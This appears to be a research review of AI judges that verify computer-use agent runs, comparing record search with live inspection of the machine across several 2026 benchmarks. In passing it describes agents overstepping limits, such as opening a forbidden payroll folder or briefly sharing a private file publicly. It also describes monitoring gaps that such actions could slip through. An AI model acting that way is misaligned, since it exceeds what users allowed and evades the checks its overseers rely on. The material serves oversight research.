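An agentic judge usually starts with the action log, which was weak evidence in AgentHorizon. Balanced accuracy was only 57.7% without screenshots, and it fell to 49.8%, no better than guessing, when the instruction was also removed.

Those tests used 524 items, which doesn't match the size of any of the benchmark's three subsets. Lù and colleagues don't name the judge in the results, but they mention Qwen 3.6 27B when they discuss them, so it was probably that model. They didn't publish a score for the complete input on the same items. In the benchmark's main results, where judges had all the screenshots, Qwen scored between 70.4% and 96.0%, depending on the subset and on whether it had tools. So the screenshots probably matter, but the size of their effect on these 524 items is unknown.

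Real agents' logs often contain more to search than the AgentHorizon recordings. Those recordings come from people, so they have no written reasoning that could lead a judge to the decisive step or mislead it.

### Searching with rules about evidence

Two papers from October 2026 each describe a system called VeriCUA. One is the trained judge by Wang, Lu and colleagues that can inspect the application an agent left open. The other, by Sun, Yu and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, can search a recording or inspect a live machine.

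Google's VeriCUA first looks over the recorded run and writes a list of requirements. It then makes up to three passes through the record, looking forward for evidence that the agent met each requirement and backward for evidence that it didn't. The judge has to cite the tool call behind each finding, and a program rejects citations that match no call. The judge can use the agent's own claims, or a screenshot taken before the action in question, to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement was met.

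This search found details that simpler judges missed. One agent had to find the nearest park, and a map 18 steps before the end showed a park closer than the one it chose. In a long desktop run, a preview showed text at the top of an image, but the user wanted it centered.

The table compares a judge that searches the record with one that reads only the last five screenshots in one request. The runs come from OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labeled runs, 284 of which form a hard subset.

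| Judge | Hard runs: accuracy | Hard runs: balanced | All runs: accuracy | All runs: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, one request | 57.0 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, searching | 70.4 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 61.6 | 61.6 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, searching | 73.1 | 69.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one request | 69.7 | 69.7 | 89.7 | 90.0 |

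Searching helped both Gemini models on the hard runs. On the full set, it barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy and slightly lowered its balanced accuracy. A stronger model given five screenshots did as well as the weaker model with search on the hard runs, and better overall. Searching also used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens a run, about ten times what three simpler judges used together.

When the search can't settle a requirement, the system falls back on a quick judgment based on the last five screenshots and the log. In one test on web tasks, the search settled 33% of runs with screenshots alone and 75% when it also had accessibility trees. Accuracy was 80.0% both times. With screenshots alone, more than half of the verdicts came from the quick judgment, so finding more evidence apparently didn't improve the final verdicts. It makes sense to search only the doubtful runs, provided that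 a judge that needs less compute can identify them.

### Inspecting the environment after the run

A record can lack the evidence a judge needs. A judge with access to the machine can open the saved file, query the application's database or visit a settings page that the agent never opened. Inspecting the machine is different from searching the record, but many papers test the two together.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, separated them by removing tools from their judge. The judge starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations. If these don't settle the verdict, it opens earlier screenshots, and if the verdict is still unclear, it runs commands or operates the desktop. The table shows the judge's agreement with test scripts on 361 desktop tasks, each attempted by two agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge throughout.

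| What the judge could use | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 final screenshots and all actions, no tools | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| Search of earlier screenshots | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Live inspection, without earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Both | 83.1% | 85.0% |

A judge that searched the record was about as accurate as one that read the last 15 screenshots, but it needed only five or six images. Adding live inspection improved agreement by five or six points. Even with live inspection, the judge was less accurate and took more steps without the earlier screenshots. The scripts wrongly failed some good runs. When people supplied the labels instead, the judge with both abilities was right about 93% of the time.

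Wang, Lu and colleagues measured a gain from 74.09% to 82.00% for their trained judge, which fits with this. They also found that the judge has to know what to check. For a task that required notes on every slide, GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge looked for a single slide without notes, which was enough to fail the run. To verify that Presenter Console was off, the trained judge named the menu that contains the setting, and the check took two steps. Without the menu's name, the same inspection tool took nine steps and didn't find the setting.

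The trained 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 74.1% across desktop, phone and web tasks, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4 with the same inspection setup. On desktop tasks, the only kind it was trained on, the two scored almost the same (82.0% and 81.9%). Its lead came from the phone and web sets, which had only 100 runs each.

Live inspection also makes it easier to reject failed runs. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, Google's VeriCUA had a false positive rate of 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for the same model judging from the final screenshot. Some of that reduction comes from the system declining to decide 22% of the runs, which the researchers counted as failures. It also recognized slightly fewer successes. But about 18 of its 28 false positives seem to be successful runs that the official script wrongly marked as failures.

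Reading stored data was especially useful on phones. With only the screen, the system reached a decision on 45% of runs and recognized 58% of the successes. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% and recognized 88%, with three false positives either way. In one case, only the music player's database could confirm that songs were in the requested order. In the same tests, the judge caught the run with three videos instead of one by reading the phone's media store. A pass over a live phone took about 39,000 tokens, far fewer than searching a recording on OSReward.

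### When the judge finds the evidence and still gets it wrong

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without live tools on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office software. For files, databases and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state. Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so a weaker model with tools can match a stronger one without them.

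The gains varied by type of task. On spreadsheets, GPT-5 mini's false positive rate fell from 37% to 9%, although that set has only 38 runs. On file tasks, DeepSeek failed far fewer good runs when it had tools to open every file (9% instead of 30%), but it still passed 49% of the failed runs, the same as without tools.

Shi and colleagues examined the causes of DeepSeek's errors on those file tasks. Only about 7% came from skipping a necessary check or using the wrong tool. In 56%, the judge misread what a tool returned, and in 37% it had the right evidence but reasoned badly. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge found seven pairs and saw that one file from each pair was still in its original place. It recognized that this failed a strict reading of the instruction, but passed the run because the agent's interpretation seemed defensible.

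In another task, the agent had to fix a bug in a program but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the entire file but focused on the agent's edit and didn't check the line with the bug. Giving the judge more access won't fix mistakes like these. More reasoning helped only up to a point, with GPT-5 mini scoring 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

### What the final state can't show

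Live inspection finds what the agent left behind, and some faults leave nothing. The table compares it with searching the record.

| Evidence | In the record | In the environment afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A setting on a page the agent never opened | Missing | Available |
| Whether an edit reached the saved file | Only if the agent checked the file | Available |
| A deleted spreadsheet row | In the screenshots before and after the deletion | Only if there is a copy from before the run |
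| A private file that the agent shared publicly for a minute | In a screenshot or log entry, if one shows it | Gone, unless the application keeps a history |
| An unsaved edit | On screen, if a screenshot shows it | Available until something closes the application |

A copy of the starting state helps with the deleted taxi fare, because a program can compare the workbook before and after the run and report the missing row. Google's VeriCUA saves the phone's application data before each run for this purpose. But it also prompts the model not to add requirements beyond those in the instruction, so a rubric for the expenses task might not include the other rows. Its prompt for recordings includes the rule "if the end-state is right, the route does not matter." A judge following that rule would ignore the fact that an agent opened a forbidden payroll folder, even if a screenshot showed it.

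The judge also has to inspect the environment while it still exists, and inspecting it can change the state being checked. For example, opening another window may close a dialog or discard an unsaved edit. Google's VeriCUA therefore allows only a fixed list of read-only commands on a live machine, and it reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen.

Replaying the run can restore a lost environment, but only if the same actions lead to the same result. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested their judge only on runs that had the same outcome in six replays, so their results may not hold for less predictable software. Outside a test environment, a replay could also send an email or make a payment a second time. For work on real accounts, a developer can have a program copy the affected files and records before and after the run, and give the judge both sets along with the log.
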